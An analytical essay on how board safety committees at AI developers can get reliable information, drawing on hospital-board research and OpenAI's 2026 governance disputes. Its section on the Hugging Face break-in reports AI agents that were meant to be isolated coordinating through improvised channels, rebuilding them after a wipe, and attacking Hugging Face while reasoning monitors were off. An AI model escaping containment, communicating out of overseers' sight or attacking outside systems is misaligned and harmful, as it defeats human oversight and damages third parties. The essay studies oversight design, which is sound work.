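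Audits avoid this problem because inspectors visit the hospital and check for themselves, but Botje and colleagues had audit data for only 63 of the 155 hospitals. On an audited 14-point index of clinical safety practices, such as preventing falls and infections, hospitals whose boards discussed quality at most meetings scored about 1.8 points higher than those whose boards discussed it less often. The difference was about the same for hospitals whose boards discussed quality at every meeting, but only the first difference was statistically significant. Neither difference was significant on a second audited index, which covered compliance with quality procedures. All the differences were in the same direction, so the small sample may explain why most were not significant.

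These European "executive boards" also differ from the boards of AI developers in that they run the hospital day to day and meet 36 times a year on average. This makes them closer to management, so the results are better evidence that senior managers' attention matters than that part-time directors' attention does.

### English boards and staff who raise concerns

English hospital boards usually have 11 to 14 members, most of them outside directors and the rest executives, including the chief executive, according to *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* (2019). Much of the recent interest in these boards in England stems from serious failures of care at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust. Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry, found that the trust's board had not listened to the concerns of patients and staff.

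In *Effective board governance of safe care* (2016), Mannion, Freeman and colleagues surveyed boards across England's National Health Service and found no significant link between what boards reported about themselves and any measure of patient safety. *Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?* (2017), a paper from the same project, describes the method. Directors rated their own board on 65 statements about its competence, such as whether it understood the organization's culture and thought strategically. The team received 334 responses from 95 of the 144 trusts (organizations that run one or more hospitals) that existed at the time. They compared each trust's average rating with 13 measures of safety and quality.

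The only statistically significant result was for infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. If 13 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about half, so a single significant result is very weak evidence.

The team also compared the ratings with a national survey that asked hospital staff nine questions about how their employer handled errors and concerns. Trusts whose boards rated themselves as more competent had significantly more staff who would feel safe raising a concern, and significantly more who were confident that the organization would address it. These trusts also did better on the other seven questions, but those differences weren't statistically significant. If board ratings were unrelated to staff answers and the nine questions were independent, all nine results would favor these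 trusts only about once in 500 tries. But the same people answered all nine questions, so the results aren't independent and the pattern is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

This is still a better test than most, because directors rated the board while staff described the hospital. A chief executive who exaggerates the board's merits cannot also control whether nurses say in a national survey that they feel safe speaking up. The authors suggest that a board which understands its organization's values may support a more open culture. But directors might equally well feel competent because people in their hospital already speak freely.

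The lack of a link with patient safety has at least two possible explanations. A board's competence may make little difference to patients, or the researchers may have been unable to detect the difference because nearly all the boards rated themselves highly, each trust's rating came from fewer than four people on average, and measures for a whole trust combine results from good and bad wards. The American links with mortality in the table above came from questions about what boards did, but opinions of a board can be informative too. One American study in the review by Parand and colleagues found better process scores and lower mortality at hospitals whose managers thought their board oversaw quality effectively. Questions about specific practices probably still deserve somewhat more weight, because "do you have a quality committee?" is much harder to answer generously than "does your board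 think strategically?"

For *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017) watched boards at work instead of relying on self-ratings. Over 30 months, they observed two public board meetings at each of 15 English healthcare organizations, about 60 hours in all, read the papers for those meetings and interviewed board members 65 times. They then graded each board on eight aspects of how it governed quality, such as whether it used data to decide on action and how its members challenged each other. Overall, they rated five boards high, two low and the rest in between.

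At one of the low-rated boards, the quality committee had failed to reach a quorum three times in a row. A survey like Jiang's would still have counted that organization as having a board quality committee. High-rated boards relied heavily on their committees. They took the committee's report as read and spent the full board's time on the few problems the committee had escalated, whereas weaker boards went through the whole report again.

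At low-rated organizations, executives sometimes put a "positive spin" on poor results or presented overly optimistic forecasts, and outside directors did not always challenge them. In one meeting, a newly appointed chair told an executive that the board needed realism, without "an element of wishful thinking". A questionnaire would probably miss an exchange like that.

The method has limits. The team saw only the public part of board meetings and no committee meetings, so they judged the committees mostly by what reached the full board. Only one researcher assigned the grades. Most importantly, the grades describe how boards behaved, and the team did not test whether patients at high-rated organizations did better.

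### Did the boards cause the better care?

Of the 19 studies that Parand and colleagues reviewed, 18 collected their data at one point in time, five included objective measures of care, and only one reported adequate controls for other differences between hospitals. *Hospital board oversight of quality and patient safety* (Millar, Mannion and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 122 papers and also found that most were one-off surveys, and that most were American.

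The people answering the surveys usually had a stake in the answers. In Jiang's research, chief executives described the boards that employ them, and the Governance Institute, a membership organization for hospital boards, paid for and ran the survey. Even honest directors can be badly wrong about their own hospital. Duckett's *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* describes a 2012 survey in Victoria, Australia, in which virtually all board members believed that their hospital's care was at least as good as the typical hospital's.

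Confounding is harder to fix. It occurs when a third factor produces both things a researcher is comparing, so that they are correlated although neither affects the other. Good management is the obvious possibility here, because a well-run hospital is likely both to treat patients well and to have an up-to-date set of board committees.

In a hypothetical group of 200 hospitals of equal size, board quality committees have no effect on patients. Half the hospitals are well run, and 6% of their patients die. The other half are badly run, and 9% of their patients die. Eighty of the well-run hospitals have a committee, but only 20 of the badly run ones do.

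| | With a committee | Death rate | Without a committee | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run hospitals | 80 | 6% | 20 | 6% |
| Badly run hospitals | 20 | 9% | 80 | 9% |
| All hospitals | 100 | 6.6% | 100 | 8.4% |

In the bottom row, hospitals with committees lose 18 fewer patients per 1,000, almost exactly the gap in the 2009 paper, even though the committees in this example have no effect. With a milder imbalance, in which 60 of the well-run hospitals and 40 of the badly run ones have a committee, the gap shrinks to six per 1,000, the same as in the 2008 paper.

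The gap would disappear if researchers compared well-run hospitals only with each other, but no dataset records whether a hospital is well run. Researchers instead adjust for what they can measure, such as number of beds or teaching status, and these are rough proxies for good management.

The American gap is suspiciously large. If the 2009 figures are percentages, patients at hospitals with a committee had about 23% lower odds of dying. In the research that the Commonwealth Fund summarized, high scores on recommended treatments were associated with odds only 7% to 15% lower. The comparison is rough because the conditions and hospitals were different, but it is hard to believe that a committee of directors does more for survival than giving patients the right treatment. Other differences between the hospitals probably explain some of the gap.

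Bias can also make committees look less useful than they are, because a hospital in trouble may set one up after regulators and newspapers start asking questions. The 2017 English paper similarly notes that a hospital's performance may affect how its board behaves as much as the board affects performance.

The share of American community hospitals whose boards had a quality committee rose from 51% in 2003 to 88% in 2010, according to *Maximizing the Effectiveness of the Board's Quality Committee* (Stepnick, 2015). Researchers could have checked whether deaths fell faster at hospitals that added a committee than at similar hospitals that did not, but none of the studies of committees described here did so. Stepnick, writing for the Governance Institute, concedes that some committees seem to have little or no impact, and that many boards set one up "only to cede control to management and the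 medical staff".

Six of the 15 English organizations had received a board development program, and Jones and colleagues matched each of them with a similar organization that had not. Two of the six organizations in each group earned a high overall rating. The paper does not present this as a test of the program, and the ratings pool evidence from the whole period, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether training works. Still, it suggests that deliberately improving a board may be harder than finding and describing a good one.

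The most reasonable reading is that a board's attention to quality probably helps a little, and that the published gaps overstate by how much.

### What carries over to AI developers

A hospital board can find out whether it is doing a good job. In a hospital that treats 5,000 seriously ill patients a year, a normal death rate of 7% means 350 deaths. If care deteriorates and the rate rises to 8%, about 400 patients will die. Chance alone rarely moves the total by more than about 36 either way, so a board that reads its figures should notice the increase within a year.

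Now suppose two AI developers each release ten models a year. Each release has a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm if the developer's committee is careful, and a 1% chance if it is careless. The careful developer has a 99% chance of causing no severe harm in a year, and the careless one has a 90% chance. Even after five years and 50 releases, the careless developer would have about a 60% chance of having caused none. In that case, its directors could sincerely believe that their oversight was working, and an outside researcher could not tell from the two companies' safety records which committee was more careful.

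Developers have smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards, or agents that access systems they were supposed to stay out of. A committee could track these each quarter, much as a hospital board tracks infections. But it would be hard to know whether fewer small failures mean a lower risk of a large one. Even with data on millions of patients, hospital researchers have argued for years over whether death rates reflect quality of care.

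Hospital directors can also compare their hospital with others. The American government publishes process scores for thousands of hospitals, all calculated in the same way, and the dashboards in Jiang's research used national benchmarks. AI developers choose their own tests and define their own thresholds. If an AI company's director learns that safeguards blocked 97% of attacks, there is no standard figure from other companies to compare that with, and the attacks may have been easier than those used elsewhere.

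Hospital work also changes slowly enough for a checklist to stay useful. Aspirin was a sensible treatment for heart attacks when the surveys went out in 2006, and it still was when the results appeared three years later. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a process score would be the share of required tests and safeguards that staff completed before a model went into use. Directors could use that score today to check whether the company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules suit a model that can do something no earlier model could.

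The finding about new clinical programs probably applies best to staged releases. A hospital board that sets criteria for a new heart surgery unit can watch the first hundred operations and close the unit if they go badly. A developer that runs a model on its own servers for a small group of users is in a similar position, unlike one that has published a model for anyone to download.

The link between boards and staff confidence may be the most useful result for AI. It doesn't depend on counting deaths, though it rests on one survey and the causation could run in either direction. Engineers who run the tests will often know about a problem before any director does, and a committee that makes them feel safe reporting it learns things that no formal briefing would contain. A developer could easily measure this confidence by asking its safety staff the two questions the English hospitals asked,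 and could give the answers directly to the committee.

Many English hospital trusts have a separate board of governors that appoints the outside directors, so that those directors answer to someone other than management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also has the power to choose directors. Mannion and colleagues reported in 2016 that people generally saw the hospital governors as well-meaning but largely ineffective at making care safer. Anthropic's trustees may do better, because they are far fewer and have better access to the company's leaders. But the power to choose directors did not give the English governors much influence over safety.

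## What management knows and the committee does not

The managers who want to release a model also control most of the evidence directors see about it, and they don't have to lie to benefit from knowing more than the directors do.

### Who chooses the evidence

Economists call the study of this arrangement agency theory. A principal, such as a board, hands work to an agent, such as management, whose interests differ somewhat from its own and whose work it cannot watch directly. The principal can respond by measuring results or by checking how the agent does the job. Jiang, Lockee and Fraser used the theory in their 2012 study of 445 American hospitals and sorted board practices into the same two categories. Outcome-based practices measure and report the hospital's performance, while behavior-based practices deal with the actions and processes that good care depends on.

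Severe harms from AI are too rare for a board safety committee to judge safety by counting them, so it has to rely mostly on management's account of which tests staff ran, how hard they tried to break the safeguards, and what they did about failures.

Managers choose which test results the committee sees. If staff run 40 tests on a new model and three give worrying results, but the briefing has room for only ten, a manager who thinks those three tests were badly designed may leave them out, and may be right. Timing also affects what directors can do about a problem, since they can ask for another test six weeks before a launch but mostly can't the evening before. The statement "We found no evidence that the model can help build a weapon" is true whether ten experts spent two months trying to get that help or one engineer spent an afternoon, so directors can't tell from it how thorough the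 testing was.

Most of this filtering is probably honest. Part-time directors can't read every test log, so managers have to select what to show them. People who have spent a year building a model also tend to believe in it. Honest filtering is harder for a committee to catch than lying, because no single statement in the briefing is false.

Jiang and colleagues linked better care to giving directors and doctors as much say as managers over which quality issues are discussed. The link is only a correlation, but it fits the theory, because whoever sets the agenda decides which problems the directors hear about.

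In theory, management can get away with withholding bad news only if the committee does not know that the evidence exists. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when buyers know a seller can prove how good a product is, they treat silence as a bad sign, so sellers with anything decent to show will show it. Similarly, a committee that knows staff ran a test for help with biological weapons can ask why the result is missing, but one that has never heard of the test will take a clean briefing at face value. This is a good reason for a committee to approve the list of tests before staff run them.

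According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter testified that besides the two delays it formally requested, OpenAI's committee had many times asked for more information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. That is encouraging, but directors can only ask for data they have some reason to think is missing.

### How much silence is worth

A hypothetical example shows what a committee should conclude when management raises no concern. Suppose 10% of a developer's new models are too unsafe to release, and management flags 60% of these to the committee and never flags a safe one.

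If 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe and management flags 60 of those, it stays silent about the other 940, of which 40 are unsafe. Silence is useful to the committee because it lowers the committee's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 40 in 940, or about 4%.

If management flags only 20% of the unsafe models, it stays silent about 980 models, of which 80 are unsafe. The chance that an unflagged model is unsafe is then about 8%, down from 10%, so the committee learns little from management's silence. In general, if a share *p* of models is unsafe and management flags a share *f* of those, the chance that an unflagged model is unsafe is *p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*).

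If an independent assessor examines the models that management did not flag and catches half of the 80 unsafe ones, 40 unsafe models remain among 940, and the estimate returns to about 4%. An assessor with poor access who catches only a tenth of them barely lowers the estimate.

| Unsafe models flagged by management | Share of the rest caught by an assessor | Unsafe models nobody mentions | Chance that an unmentioned model is unsafe |
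|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | No assessor | 40 of 940 | 4.3% |
| 20 of 100 | No assessor | 80 of 980 | 8.2% |
| 20 of 100 | Half | 40 of 940 | 4.3% |
| 20 of 100 | A tenth | 72 of 972 | 7.4% |

The committee's main difficulty is that it doesn't know what share of unsafe models management flags. If it thinks the share is 60% and the true figure is 20%, it will underestimate the risk by about half. It will be slow to correct this mistake from experience, because a year without flags is more likely than not in either case. At a developer that releases ten models a year, management that flags 60% of unsafe models has a 54% chance of flagging nothing all year, and management that flags 20% has an 82% chance.

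An assessor also helps the committee judge management. If the assessor catches half of the unsafe models that management doesn't flag, it will catch 40% of all unsafe models when management flags 20% of them, but only 20% when management flags 60%. Because a catch is more likely when management flags less, even one should make directors trust management somewhat less. Managers who expect an assessor to find a problem also have more reason to report it first.

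### Two English hospitals

The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust shows how much a board's view of care can differ from what patients see. Robert Francis's public inquiry, which reported in February 2013, dealt mainly with 2005 to 2009. Patients at Stafford Hospital and their families knew how bad the care was. Staff left some patients in soiled bedding for long periods, put water out of their reach, and failed to help people who could not feed themselves. Some nurses knew too. In 2007, Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported that senior nurses were pressing staff to falsify waiting times. Managers did not resolve her complaint.

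The board focused on waiting-time targets, the trust's finances and its application for foundation status, which would give it more independence from the government. Francis concluded that the trust took false assurance from good news and tried to explain away bad news. When figures published in 2007 showed an unusually high death rate, its leaders blamed the way staff had recorded patients' illnesses. The trust won foundation status in February 2008, and the following month the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of hospital care, opened an investigation.

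The directors share the blame with the managers who kept information from them, because the death rate was public and families were complaining. Better reports would have helped only if the directors had also wanted to know what was wrong.

At the Countess of Chester Hospital, doctors suspected that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was harming babies. A jury later convicted her of murdering seven. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, published on 15 September 2026, covers events at the hospital from 2015 to 2018. According to *'Complete failure' to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026), Lady Justice Thirlwall found "a complete failure" to protect babies on the unit, even though doctors had repeatedly raised concerns.

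In *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, Ham (2026) writes that the inquiry described the chief executive, the medical director and the nursing director as unwilling to take the doctors' concerns seriously and as acting to protect the hospital's reputation. It accused the chief executive of "spin" and the medical director of trying to control the narrative. Ham says the report omitted the failure of corporate governance and the role of the board.

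The inquiry has reported, but what the directors knew is still disputed. Sir Duncan Nichol, who chaired the board at the time, said in 2023 that executives had misled it. By his account, they told the directors in late 2016 that outside reviews had found no sign of criminal activity by any individual, although the main reviewer had said she lacked the time to examine the cases in depth. The former chief executive, Tony Chambers, replied that what he shared with the board was honest and reflected the best understanding at the time. If Nichol is right, the directors could have caught the discrepancy by reading the reviewer's report or talking to her for half an hour.

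### What OpenAI's directors were not told

Two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 have since described problems with the information the board received. Helen Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working.

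OpenAI's management may have had a fairly innocent reason for not treating ChatGPT as a major launch. The product put a chat window on a type of model that OpenAI already offered to developers, and the company expected a modest research preview, but it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. A board that hears only about "major" launches depends on management to predict which launches will be major, and management's prediction about ChatGPT was badly wrong.

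In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said at a meeting that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's approval, and that the independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

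Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, she said she had once been cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, but by 2023, she testified, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

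The jury also heard about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced shortly before Altman's dismissal. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence that the conduct occurred, but it is sound, because directors cannot rely on safety reviews if they cannot count on being told whether one took place.

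OpenAI's lawyer attacked Schizer's credentials, arguing that he knew nothing about AI technology. Altman had earlier said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, responded to Toner in 2024 by pointing to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. But the directors could have dismissed him for other reasons and still have received inaccurate information about safety.

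### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested whether important information would reach OpenAI's current committee. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began using an improvised message board. A team noticed such messages as early as May but did not understand their significance. |
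| 27 June | Staff traced suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which also wiped the message board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. At about this time, the agents found another way to communicate. |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI did not realize for about a week that its models were responsible. |
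| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. Only after this did OpenAI make the connection. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack. |

What the committee knew on any of these dates is not public. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any role in these decisions, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI has said that the committee is now overseeing the investigation.

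Different teams seem to have known about different parts of what happened, and senior management may have known almost as little as the committee. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these evaluations. The dates don't suggest that Altman, the chief executive, knew about an attack and hid it. If a director had asked him in June whether anything was wrong, he might truthfully have said no.

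Honest managers would therefore not have been enough. The committee would have needed a rule requiring automatic notice of certain events, such as any communication between agents that are supposed to be isolated, whether or not staff thought them serious. Under such a rule, the committee would have received a notice in May, or at the latest when the server crashed, while OpenAI could still have prevented the attack.

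Part-time directors probably would not have recognized a danger that OpenAI's own specialists had missed, but having to write the notice might have made someone senior look at the evidence again. The warnings are also easier to pick out in hindsight. People who run thousands of agents see plenty of odd behavior, most of it harmless, so a rule broad enough to cover the message board would also have produced some false alarms for the committee. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

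### The letter from three researchers

In October 2026, the committee received a letter from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed a week earlier. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Mikita Balesni had tested models for misaligned behavior and worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors.

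Korbak, Wang and Balesni were mainly concerned about how the dismissals affected the people who remained at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that how OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to write down clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

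OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers reject this account. They deny being the source of a news report about new, less monitorable model designs. They say Korbak tried to follow the company's policies on the Hugging Face investigation while the company was still writing them. They also say Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting work, asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, and, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. They mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised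 with them.

Outsiders cannot settle this because the researchers want to clear their names, OpenAI wants to defend its decision, and the company has not published its evidence. The committee is much better placed, since it can ask for the investigation file and interview the people involved. It is not publicly known whether it has done so.

The committee has reason to worry even if OpenAI is right on every point. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably share less, with each other and with directors. In the worked example, this would lower the share of unsafe models that management flags from 60% towards 20%, because managers cannot pass on what their staff no longer tell them. The committee would notice only that its briefings raised fewer concerns. Balesni had been discussing his work with board members and senior executives, apparently with their support,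 so his dismissal may also make others hesitate before speaking to a director.

### Letting staff reach the committee

The easiest remedy is to let directors hear from staff without a manager in between. OpenAI promised some of this in 2024, when it said the committee would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the company's safety and security teams. It did not say who would choose the representatives or whether managers would sit in.

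Employees have a formal way to raise safety concerns, but those concerns may not reach the committee. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, encourages staff to start with ordinary discussion. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use a hotline that Compliance runs, anonymously if they wish. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the issue, or escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board safety committee "as appropriate". A department of the company that the committee oversees therefore decides whether the committee hears about the concern.

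The policy is also weaker on safety than on misconduct. A report of misconduct such as fraud leads to fact-finding, and the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern has no such deadlines, and its review is explicitly not a formal investigation. The review checks whether the right decision-makers have enough information, a narrower question than whether their decision is safe. An intentional breach of safety policy counts as misconduct, but "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is listed as an example of a safety concern. If a team carelessly skips a required test, a colleague's report of it may well be treated as a safety concern, with no deadline for a response.

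Employees can go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and the policy points them to the California attorney general's hotline. It describes that route more directly than any route to the company's own safety committee. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to share certain anonymous safety reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. But OpenAI's committee sits on the foundation's board, so whether its members receive those reports may depend on whether the company counts them among its directors.

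OpenAI reasonably argues that safety concerns should start in normal channels because people need a lot of context to resolve them. A director who hears one engineer's side of a technical disagreement could easily get it wrong, and managers will resent colleagues who go over their heads. A committee can avoid most of these problems and still let staff come to it directly. It could receive a list of every safety concern that Compliance closed, with a brief reason for each, and pick a few to examine. It could also choose some of the staff it meets and talk to them without managers present.

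### An audit team that works for the board

Direct access depends on employees being willing to come forward. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed internal audit as a more systematic approach in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Banks and many other large companies have them.

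At an AI developer, auditors might take the last five releases and check whether staff ran every test the safety framework requires, whether the results in the briefings match the original records, and whether anyone's objections were dropped. In May 2026, they could have asked which evaluations the monitors covered. Schuett adds that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Such a contact point could let OpenAI employees reach directors without going through a management department.

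Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that auditors are only as good as their ability to recognize bad practices. The last problem is serious at an AI developer. Auditors can easily tell that a test is missing, but only someone who could design the tests can tell that one is too weak, and developers pay such people extremely well to design tests.

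Reporting directly to the board gives auditors much less protection if the chief executive still controls the chief auditor's job, budget or bonus. A safety committee that wants independent auditors should approve the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, and agree the annual audit plan with them. Most developers have not yet set this up, judging by their safety frameworks' poor scores on internal audit.

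### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has instead begun by bringing in outsiders. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants.

Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking embedded evaluation work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it.

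The four have different jobs. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run, under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

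Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest published account of who decides what. In a six-week project starting in early December, Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests capture problems such as deception. It will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information before publication. Transluce accepts no payment beyond its computing costs and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

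Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and the board safety committee, and if that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete findings without redactions, presumably including results on internal models, which Transluce may not publish at all. This is an improvement for the directors because they will have a document about OpenAI's models that management did not write and cannot cut.

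The outcome is less clear if the committee agrees with the assessor, because Transluce does not say that the committee's view on access would bind management. The committee could probably insist by using its wider powers over safety practices, but OpenAI has not published the text of those powers, so Transluce may have to try this to learn whether it works.

Conversations with staff are the weakest part of the program. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who had noticed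 the agents' message board in May would have been ideal for an assessor to meet, but quite likely not on such a list.

To publish a fact from these conversations, Apollo must also either establish it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it formally. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Some restrictions are reasonable, because the assessors will be handling trade secrets and models that thieves would want to steal. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run the program, but he also concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like".

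The assessors also don't examine much of what a release decision involves. OpenAI chose to focus this phase on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That suits the problem that led to the break-in, but a director who wants a second opinion on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon will have to get it from someone else. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details, so the committee could choose some of the questions itself.

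## What summary reports show and hide

Even if managers at an AI developer hide nothing and want the board safety committee to understand every risk, they have to condense months of testing into something a part-time director can read. Directors often get a dashboard, a short set of indicators that is usually colour-coded. A dashboard can alarm them over a chance result, or reassure them with a test that was too small to find the problem.

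A dashboard is probably still better than no figures. In the 2009 survey that Parand and colleagues summarized, hospitals whose boards used a dashboard with national benchmarks did better. But how much directors learn from a dashboard depends on how staff build it.

### Hospital charts and chance

English hospital boards get plenty of data. Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017), in *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures*, picked 30 hospital trusts at random and went through one set of board papers from each. The median set ran to 148 pages and contained about 40 charts. Of the 589 charts on quality and safety, only 88, or 15%, gave any indication of how far the figures might move by chance. Thirteen of the 30 boards had no such chart at all. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 6%, because it divides by all 1,488 charts, including those on finance and staffing.)

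Small counts can vary a lot from month to month even when the underlying risk stays the same. If patients on a hospital ward have an average of 4 falls a month, and falls happen independently of one another, the number of falls in a month follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* falls is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*!, so the chance of 7 or more is about 11%. Over twelve months, the chance that at least one month reaches 7 is 1 − 0.889¹², or about 76%.

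| Falls in one month | Chance in any given month | Chance of at least one such month in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 76% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 23% |
| 11 or more | 0.3% | 3% |

If the hospital colours a month red at 7 falls, the ward will probably turn red at least once a year even if its care doesn't change. The board will ask for an explanation, and the ward manager will find one, perhaps a new nurse or a wet floor. The next month will probably have fewer falls, because most months do, and they will conclude that the response worked. With more indicators, false alarms become more frequent. A dashboard with 16 independent measures that each turn red this often would have at least one false alarm in about 85% of months.

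A control chart shows the range of ordinary variation. It has a centre line at the average and control lines on either side, usually two or three standard deviations away. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so this ward's average of 4 falls a month gives a standard deviation of 2 and upper lines at 8 and 10. A month with 7 falls needs no special explanation, but somebody should find out what happened in a month with 11, which is above both lines.

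Schmidtke and colleagues redrew a real chart from one hospital's papers in this way. The original showed a December peak in the readmission rate that might easily have led a director to call for an investigation. Adding lines at three standard deviations showed that the peak was within ordinary variation and made the unusually low rate in May more noticeable.

Control charts can be slow to pick up a moderate decline. If care on the ward deteriorates and the average number of falls rises from 4 to 6 a month, each month has only about a 4% chance of passing the upper line, and there is a 59% chance that no month will pass it all year. The yearly total would show the change much more clearly, rising from about 48 to about 72, which is more than three standard deviations above 48 (69). Directors should therefore also look at longer periods and at patterns such as five consecutive rises. Patient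 Safety Learning's *‘Show me the data’* (2022) summarizes an editorial that similarly recommends showing monthly points over a long period instead of a simplified figure.

There is reasonably good evidence that the charts help patients. *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) cites two randomized trials of control charts. The charts reduced hospital infections in one trial and harm from surgery in the other. Because they were randomized, these trials are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the surveys of board practices. However, outside organizations prepared the charts, and neither trial shows that directors make better decisions with them.

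Boards can change what they read. Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, counted 6,287 charts in 40 sets of board papers. At ten hospitals whose directors and analysts took a short course, the share of control charts rose from 7% to 21%, while at ten similar hospitals it stayed near 1%. The later randomized trial, with 15 hospitals, found a rise of about 30 percentage points both with and without the course. Control charts were apparently spreading anyway, and the trial was too small to show whether the course sped this up. The course for directors took an hour and a half, so even a busy AI safety committee could fit it in.

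### Traffic lights and the main dashboard

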